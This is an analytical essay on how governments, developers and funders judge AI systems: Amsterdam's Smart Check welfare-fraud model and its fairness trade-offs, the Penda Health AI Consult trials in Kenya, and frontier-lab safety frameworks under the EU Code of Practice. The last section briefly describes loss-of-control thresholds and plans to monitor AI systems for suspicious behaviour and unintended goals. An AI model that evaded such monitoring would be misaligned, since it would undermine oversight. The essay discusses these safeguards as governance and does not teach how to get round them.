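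The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the disagreement in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) with a short formula. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who are true cases, and let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of true cases that the tool misses. In a group of N people there are pN true cases, and the tool catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Those people make up a fraction PPV of everyone it flags, so the number it flags wrongly is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate (FPR):

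FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for both must have different false positive rates. Suppose that in both groups 60% of flags are right and the tool misses 40% of true cases. With a base rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. With a base rate of 30%, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%.

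For example, in a group of 1,000 people with 500 true cases, the tool catches 300 and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 honest people. In a group of 1,000 with 300 true cases, it catches 180 and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 honest people. In both groups 40% of flags are wrong, but the group with more true cases gets more flags, so it has more wrongful flags among fewer honest people.

Equalising the city's chosen measure would not remove the conflict. The false positive share is 20% in the first group and 12% in the second. To bring the first group down to 12% while keeping 60% of flags correct, the tool could flag only 300 people in that group. The two groups would then be equal on three of the four measures in the table, but the tool would still flag 24% of honest people in the first group and 17% in the second. It would also miss 64% of true cases in the first group, compared with 40% in the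 second.

In Broward County, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced new charges. COMPAS could not have had equal false positive rates for the two groups without giving up equal reliability or missing a much larger share of black defendants who reoffended. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that risk scores can be equal on all three measures only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

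The Amsterdam figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. These are the shares that city staff judged worth investigating, not the shares who had committed fraud, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, that would raise the non-Dutch base rate, and the formula would include this bias as if it were a real difference between the applicants. The same objection applies to COMPAS, because new charges depend partly on whom the police arrest.

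When base rates differ, the formula rules out full equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can narrow the gaps. The formula therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' comparison to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If 90% of flags in the example above were right, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 3% instead of 40% and 17%. Smart Check was far less accurate, since at least a third of its flags in each group were wrong.

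### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The team also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few developers do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from Smart Check, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Smart Check would therefore have shifted the burden of wrongful investigation from one set of people to another, rather than just automating the existing bias.

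Staff knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias by nationality. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among applicants whose cases had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the rest, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics associated with a migration background.

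Reweighting worked by the city's own measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Before the pilot, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

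The correction had drawbacks that this measure did not show. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, because the team had corrected only for nationality. The model had already been more likely to flag honest full-time parents than other honest applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not tested for bias related to parenthood.

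Between April and August 2023, the city used the model to score 1,582 live applications, and the model flagged 408, about a quarter. The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Accounts of the pilot differ on how well the model worked. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose and the share that found a problem barely changed. The city wrote on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. These cannot both be right, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more people wrongly investigated. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening, the city could not compare the two on bias during the pilot. The rise in investigations is easy to explain, since a model that learned from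 mostly suspicious cases will set its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have fixed that, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may partly explain the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that men and women applied in equal numbers. A 22% difference would then mean about 112 women and 92 men wrongly flagged, and a fair process would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city was more cautious than the press reports and concluded that it could not determine whether the model discriminated.

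### What each group counted as success

The city was developer, funder and government at once, but the people working for it did not all want the same thing. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, judged Smart Check by whether it reduced unnecessary investigations and treated groups equally. He thought the reweighted results were good enough to continue, and after the pilot he and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, thought the fair comparison was with the caseworkers, whose bias nobody was trying to correct.

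Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination "with certainty". He later told the council that other parties would have been right to criticise him for a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council agreed with his decision on 17 April 2024.

Çapkurt points out that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, and argues that the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. The city had chosen its metric carefully, but the alderman's condition in effect set the limit on bias at zero. No model could meet that limit, and the caseworkers who took over again couldn't either.

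Çapkurt also raises a requirement that a model could meet or fail regardless of its error rates. The Netherlands' highest court for social security cases holds that authorities must be able to explain to people why they were singled out for a check. Smart Check's designers had made its scores explainable to staff, and the application form told people that an algorithm was in use. It is unclear whether flagged applicants ever learned why they were flagged.

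The outside advisers disagreed. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, of which Çapkurt is vice-chair, all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city on AI for nearly two years, wanted it to stop. He argued that balancing the results by nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that bias against them would be hard to detect. The size of the pilot supports his argument, because five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, which would leave an average of about 50 applications and 13 flags in each.

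### Objections to the purpose

The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, objected more fundamentally. The city presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered age a discriminatory risk factor and saw too little democratic control over the city's use of algorithms. It also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

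That last argument does not depend on differences between groups. If 3% of the 1,582 applications in the pilot were fraudulent, about 47 were. Even if the model had caught all of them, almost nine in ten of its 408 flags would have fallen on people who had not committed fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, and that staff checked each flag before anyone opened an investigation. But to find a small minority, the model would still have processed the personal data of everyone who did not opt out, and equal error rates would only have spread that intrusion evenly across groups.

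The city treated part of the advice as defects to fix. The team removed age and other variables that might discriminate, reduced the number of variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It did not follow the council's main recommendation, which was to stop the project. The council withdrew from the process, and the pilot began about a year later. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the development phase, which is true of the choice of variables but not of the decision to continue.

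De Koning doubts that any version would have won the council over, and thinks its members were too afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said they had wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. She and other advocates thought the city should be dealing with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and with officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested the city use an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That model would also wrongly flag some people, but they would get an unnecessary offer of help rather than an unannounced visit.

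### Could public deliberation choose the measure?

If choosing a fairness measure means choosing between values, the public could make the choice. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the reporters that such systems work only when people accept them. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that defining bias or deciding when profiling is justified is a matter of politics and ethics, and "you cannot put [it] into a checkbox". The city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

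Public deliberation could have given the choice of measure a legitimacy that it lacked when officials made it alone. It could also have set a limit on the gap between groups. If a public body had decided in advance that no group's false positive share could exceed another's by more than, say, 10%, the pilot would have had a pass mark, and the city would have known how many applications it needed to check whether the model met it.

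In the worked example, a panel that chose equal false positive shares would still be choosing to flag 24% of honest people in one group and 17% in the other. Those people could still reasonably complain. If the groups are divided by nationality or sex, they might also have a claim under discrimination law, which a panel's vote would not remove. The panel's choice also would not have made the model behave in live use as it had in tests. Reweighting met the city's measure on past applications, but the result did not hold in the pilot.

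A panel can also answer only the questions its organisers ask. The Participation Council was a form of public deliberation, and it said the city should stop. If the city had asked it only to choose among the four measures in the table, no option would have matched that view. Deliberation would have to start with whether the city should score applicants at all, and turn to measures only if the answer was yes.

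The panel's membership would then matter a great deal. The Participation Council represented people on benefits, who would face the wrongful investigations. A panel drawn from all residents would include more people who pay for welfare and will never apply for it, and it might well have approved the model. There is a good argument for giving more say to those who bear the harm, but it concerns who should have power, which no fairness measure can settle.

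Rejecting the model did not end the investigations. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always thought so. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

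## Clinical AI in Kenya: what developers, funders and health ministries measure

The people testing an AI assistant in Nairobi clinics largely agree that it reduces errors, but they do not yet know whether it makes patients healthier. The assistant, AI Consult, reads the notes that health workers type during a visit and warns them of likely mistakes. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

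Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the officer clicked a button. Since January 2025 the tool has run in the background and shown a signal at each stage of the visit. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red triggers a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision and may leave a red alert unresolved.

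### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and their colleagues worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI paid for the study. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic, which left 57 with it and 49 without.

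OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them Kenyan, to grade a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. The graders did not know which officers had AI Consult. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

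Korom and colleagues also report the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which was 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that graders still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

The physician graders saw only the notes, so better notes could look like better care. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, against 490 for those without it. The graders agreed with each other only modestly about whether a visit contained an error. When OpenAI's own models graded the same notes, they mostly found larger improvements than the physicians did. One possible reason given in the study is that the officers had already received a language model's advice on what to write.

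Patients' reports of their recovery were less clear. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by officers without it. Chance could easily explain that gap, and only about 39% of patients answered the calls. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an unreliable guide to quality. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

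Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. Reviewers found no case in which its advice caused harm. One patient died in each group, and the reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult had generated red alerts in that case, but the officer could not see them. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen levels. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but the alerts were unreliable in the first weeks and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

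### The randomised trial: no proven benefit to patients

The best evidence so far comes from a trial that began four days after the 2025 study ended. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Treatment failure covered unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

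Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is easy to misread because treatment failed for slightly more patients in the AI group. Adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence.

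The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, within a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm an effect of that size. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is:

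n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, n is about 10,800. Doubling that for two groups, and multiplying by the trial's allowance of 1.5 for similarities among one officer's patients, gives about 32,000. For a fall to 1.75%, the total is about 139,000, the same number that Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told WEMU a trial would need. After discussion with the other parties, the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

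The trial confirmed that the notes improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. Correct antibiotic use for fever did not change. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

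EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* still relied on these two studies in late October 2026. It describes the trial as testing a separate system, although Agweyu and colleagues call the two tools "almost identical".

### Four levels of evidence

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, published in April 2025, separates those questions. Abrol, Chia and colleagues wrote it for charities and aid funders that were starting to pay for AI tutors, health assistants and farming advisers. It began at the Agency Fund, which finances and builds such products. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, republished it, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has since helped to develop it.

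Evaluators first test the model by collecting typical questions, having experts write ideal answers, and scoring the AI's answers against them. They repeat the test because the same model can answer the same question differently and suppliers keep updating their models. Second, they check whether people use the product, which usually requires only records of clicks and return visits. Third, they assess whether it changes what users know, feel or do. Fourth, they assess whether it improves lives, and at what cost, by comparing people who had the product with similar people who did not.

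AI Consult has at least one measure at every level:

| Level | Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI give sound advice? | Share of responses that physicians judged potentially harmful | 7.8% (first version) |
| 2. Product | Do people use it? | Share of consultations in which officers used it | 46.8% (first version) |
| 3. User | Does it change what they do? | Share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert | About 20%, against 40% without the tool |
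| 4. Impact | Does it improve health? | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool; no significant difference after adjustment |

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,469 patient records from mid-2024, covering the first version of the tool. Physicians found that 99% of the tool's responses followed local guidelines, but 115 responses contained potentially harmful advice. Officers adopted that advice at least partly in 67 cases (58%). The tool helped to remove or reduce a risk in 118 (22%) of the 547 cases in which the officer's original notes had raised a safety concern.

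Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones only about three times in 10,000. The two groups probably applied different standards, so a limit such as "no more than 5% harmful advice" would mean little without rules for who grades the advice and how.

At the third level, Penda's main management indicator was the share of visits "left in red". In the first month, officers with the tool resolved hardly more alerts than the system recorded as resolved when it ran silently. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected officer at each clinic to coach the others, and sent all officers their own rate and ranking. The "left in red" rate fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference chance could explain, and 13% lower afterwards.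 A funder that judged AI Consult after four weeks would therefore have seen a smaller effect than one that waited eleven.

The errors that Korom and colleagues counted also belong at the third level, because they were made by clinical officers, who are the tool's users. Changes in the officers' behaviour matter to patients only if they lead to better health. The framework's own success story, which comes from education, includes evidence of better outcomes. In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, a randomised evaluation found that students using Letrus, an AI platform that comments on essays, scored higher in national writing tests. The state then expanded it to all its schools.

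### What each group accepts as proof

OpenAI and Penda presented the reduction in errors as their main finding, which is third-level evidence. They reported no measurable change in patient outcomes and called for larger studies, but still concluded that the tool could "meaningfully reduce" errors in live care. They argue that the main obstacle in health AI is now getting models to work in clinics, rather than the quality of the models. A developer who believes this would treat clinical officers acting on good advice as most of the proof that a tool works.

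Clinical officers judge the tool by whether it helps with the patient in front of them. Vyonne Njeri, an officer at Penda, told WEMU that a yellow alert had led her to check a baby's heart and find a defect she would otherwise have missed. In the 2025 survey, all 36 respondents in the AI group said the tool improved their care, although 21 of their colleagues did not reply. They complained about too many alerts, advice that kept changing, and drugs that their clinics did not stock. Officers were more guarded in practice. During the trial, they fully followed only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, and partly followed another 573.

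The Gates Foundation funded a trial of AI Consult that counts as fourth-level evidence, since its main measure was what happened to patients. OpenAI, which has a product to sell, funded a study that provided a kind of evidence that is easier to produce. This comparison covers only two studies, and OpenAI's did attempt to measure patient outcomes.

Kenya's health ministry approved the 2025 study but has set no performance level for tools like AI Consult. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided the tool was outside its remit, so no Kenyan official had to decide whether it was good enough, as the FDA does for American devices. The ministry says it wants AI to strengthen care, clinical decisions, disease surveillance and diagnosis, but the digital health figures it publishes mostly measure use. According to Radio Generation's *How Kenya's digital health reforms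 could transform patient care* (2026), the ministry had digitised 6,228 public facilities by June 2026, 93% of the total, and 2,978 were filing insurance claims electronically. These second-level measures make sense for a ministry whose immediate task is to replace paper records.

Uganda's health ministry is testing an AI system that interprets fever cases in four districts. In the first stage, village health workers did not see the system's answers, so that researchers could fairly compare them with the workers' own. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that agreement was very high, but no figure has been published. The workers will now see the system's answers, which will show whether it improves their decisions or simply replaces them.

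Kenyan patient and consumer groups have mostly commented on other systems. WVIA's *Kenyan moms turn to an AI powered chatbot* (2026) reports that HENNET, a coalition of health organisations, praises PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women, for referring them to care quickly and drawing on what mothers ask. The service's developer belongs to the coalition. The Consumers Federation of Kenya went to court over a health-data agreement with the United States. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reports that the petitioners say the agreement breaches data protection law and lacked public consultation.

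None of the four levels measures whether patients agreed to the use of their data. Of the two AI Consult studies, the trial asked patients for written consent and told them about the AI, while the 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form, with an ethics committee's approval.

Investors in AI companies have no comparable public standard. Venture funds and other private backers usually keep their investment terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them requires evidence of safety or patient benefit before investing. Their disclosures mostly cover revenue and valuation, which correspond at best to the second level.

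### When should a funder demand a trial?

The framework advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for impact trials too early. A chatbot that gives wrong answers, or that nobody opens, is unlikely to improve health, and cheap tests can reveal both problems within weeks. The framework also advises funders to see rates of invented or unsafe answers before they commission a trial.

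The Center for Global Development convened 30 experts in London in December 2025 to turn this advice into a common standard. *The London Convening*, the center's account of the meeting, reports that they agreed it would be useful to define "minimum viable evaluations", the least data collection and analysis that an organisation should do at each level. The specific measures would vary with the product, but everyone could use established routines for tracking safety and user retention. The experts also wanted results for women and vulnerable groups at all four levels, because a product that helps the average user can harm some users.

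A minimum viable evaluation supplies metrics but doesn't set limits for them. A ministry could add limits when buying a product, and the organisers see procurement as one of the standard's main uses. The Agency Fund, the Center and the research organisation IDinsight had a playbook to show governments at a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI in Geneva. Officials there were still asking what criteria to use in judging the systems they buy, according to IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026).

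IDinsight goes further than the framework on timing. It advises ministries to track measures that are available now, such as consultation time and how often staff override the AI, because a definitive study may take years and the technology will have changed by then. The trial supports the point about changing technology. It tested GPT-4o in mid-2025, and by the time it was published in June 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

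Quick measures such as consultation time and override rates are hard to interpret. In the 2025 study, a typical consultation took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and the extra time seemed to go into correcting mistakes. A ministry that wanted shorter queues would have counted the longer consultations as a failure. In the trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Overrides are ambiguous because an officer who ignores an alert may be careless or may have information that the tool lacks. Experts thought the officers' response to red alerts was justified in only 28% of the cases they reviewed.

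The opposite risk is paying for products that "feel good" without doing good, as Abrol and colleagues put it. AI Consult did well enough at the first three levels to justify wider use, but the trial did not show that patients benefited. A funder can safely stop at the third level only if fewer errors reliably lead to better health. Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* lists the search for such early indicators among the research that funders should pay for. The AI Consult trial cannot settle whether fewer errors lead to better health, because its estimate of the effect on patients was too uncertain to compare with the effect on errors.

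The trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks, and most of the delay came between the last visit and publication. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so even a trial of 139,000 patients would need only roughly a third of one year's visits. Follow-up would be the main expense, since Penda's routine calls reach only about four in ten patients. A funder considering a national roll-out could reasonably pay for that, but not one supporting a single clinic's pilot.

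Even a larger trial might not suit a tool that deals with every kind of illness. Agweyu and colleagues consider the choice of main outcome an open question, because measures for any single disease miss most of what the tool does, and deaths and hospital admissions are too rare in primary care. Penda is also an unusually well-run network with regular audits, so the tool may have had less to correct there than it would in a poorly equipped public clinic. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that the findings may also not carry over to richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

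### What four cents buys

The framework's fourth level also covers whether a product is good value, which depends on what the money is meant to buy. In the trial, the language model cost an average of $0.04 per patient, excluding the software, the coaching and the officers' time. Nobody has published the full cost, so the last column of the table uses an illustrative total of $0.50 per visit.

| What the money buys | Visits needed | Model fee only, $0.04 a visit | All costs, assumed at $0.50 a visit |
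|---|---|---|---|
| One visit checked by the tool | 1 | $0.04 | $0.50 |
| One treatment error avoided | 13.9 | $0.56 | $6.95 |
| One diagnostic error avoided | 18.1 | $0.72 | $9.05 |
| One treatment failure avoided | 200 | $8 | $100 |
| One year of healthy life gained | 10,400 | $416 | $5,200 |

The number of visits needed to avoid one error comes from the 2025 study. The figure of 200 visits per failure avoided comes from the trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The table assumes that each avoided failure saves a patient one week of illness, so 52 avoided failures add up to one year of healthy life. Health economists usually count these years as disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health.

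The last row depends largely on that assumption. If one in every 100 failures avoided would have been a death, with 50 healthy years lost, the cost per healthy year saved would fall from $416 to about $15 counting only the model fee, and from $5,200 to about $190 at the assumed full cost. Neither study measured how much healthy life the tool saves.

The tool may not prevent any treatment failures. At the favourable end of the trial's range, it prevents 13 failures per 1,000 patients, so avoiding one would take 77 visits and about $3 in model fees. At the other end, it adds one failure per 1,000 patients and would not be worth buying at any price. A developer that quotes $0.56 per treatment error avoided and a ministry that sees no proven health gain for its money could both be using correct figures. Even with a firm estimate, the ministry would have to decide how much a year of healthy life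 is worth, which comes close to putting a money value on a life.

Spending on antibiotics in the trial was also $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, nearly four times the model fee. The researchers looked for this saving after the trial had ended and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so it needs confirming. If it is confirmed, the saving would go mainly to the patients and insurers who pay for the medicines, while Penda would pay for the model and sell fewer antibiotics from its own pharmacies.

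## Frontier model limits: company safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

The harms that people fear most from frontier models, such as a wave of automated cyberattacks or an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, have not happened. Researchers cannot study them in a trial like the one in Nairobi, which compared patients whose clinicians had AI Consult with patients whose clinicians did not. Companies want to act before these harms occur, so they have written rules for themselves, usually called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve frameworks, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that describes what a framework should contain and when a company may go ahead with a model.

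### From a feared harm to a safeguard

The frameworks share a basic sequence. A company names a harm, sets a capability threshold by describing the ability a model would need to cause it, tests its models for that ability, and lists the safeguards required once a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI checks for this ability through internal tests and expert assessments. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk,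 company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

The framework does not tie either level to a particular score. Success against practice systems also does not show whether a model could break into many real, well-defended ones, so OpenAI has to judge whether the results meet the High or Critical level. It promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, the same condition applies during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards.

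Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for the risk that AI systems speed up AI research until people can no longer follow or control it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. Anthropic could build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress could double, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at a baseline pace. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the progress it would expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. AI must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, because more staff or computing power can speed up progress too.

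Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to systematically assess whether its models pursue unintended goals, and to produce risk reports that outsiders review.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, the level depends on "uplift", or how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Google runs early-warning tests for these levels. If a model reaches one, Google either draws up a mitigation plan or suspends the model's deployment until it has dealt with the risk. The framework also recommends how well Google should protect a model's weights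 (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and maps each recommendation to the RAND Corporation's scale of security levels.

The previous version of Google's framework, from September 2025, also had a level for AI research, at which models "substantially accelerate" progress beyond historical rates. Anthropic set a nearly equivalent threshold at a factor of two. The number makes Anthropic's threshold easier to debate, since outsiders can ask whether the factor is 1.5 or 2.5, but someone still has to estimate a baseline that nobody can observe.

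### What the Code requires before a company proceeds

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) covers "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause. Companies can voluntarily follow the chapter to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, but "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

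Commitment 4 of the Code commits signatories to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria". Measure 4.1 requires them to divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company may use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four risks that the Code specifies for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

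The company must then apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and people who find ways around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the size of this margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a numerical one would be hard to set. Its first policy, from 2023, included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but a year later the company admitted that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead, and rewrote the policy.

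Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must take measures before proceeding, such as holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

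Before release, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision. The office is the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. In the report, the company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and disclose whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. A signatory must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. These requirements make the company's reasoning visible to a regulator, which none of the three company frameworks does by itself.

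The company still sets the limit. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate may be in words, and one of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A fixed numerical limit would be hard to set because reliable probabilities are scarce, and one written in 2025 might not suit the models of 2026. Without one, two companies could assess identical models, follow the Code correctly, and reach opposite decisions. Measure 4.1 requires each company to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so the AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the Code states no limit to judge it against.

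The Code's security requirements also depend on what other developers release. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since protecting the weaker model from theft would achieve little. But this means a single developer can exempt every less capable model by publishing the weights of a powerful one. Similarly, a reckless competitor can lower the standard when companies use each other's models as a baseline.

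| Document | The limit in the example | Who sets it | What follows when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own | OpenAI | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic's policy | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic | Closer monitoring, alignment assessments and published risk reports |
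| Google DeepMind's framework | A model gives attackers enough "uplift" to risk severe harm | Google DeepMind | A mitigation plan, or no deployment until Google has addressed the risk |
| EU Code | Measurable tiers of capability, with a safety margin | Each signatory, which justifies its choice to the AI Office | No proceeding until the company judges the risk acceptable |

None of the four limits is a probability. Each defines a capability, and someone then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

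### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

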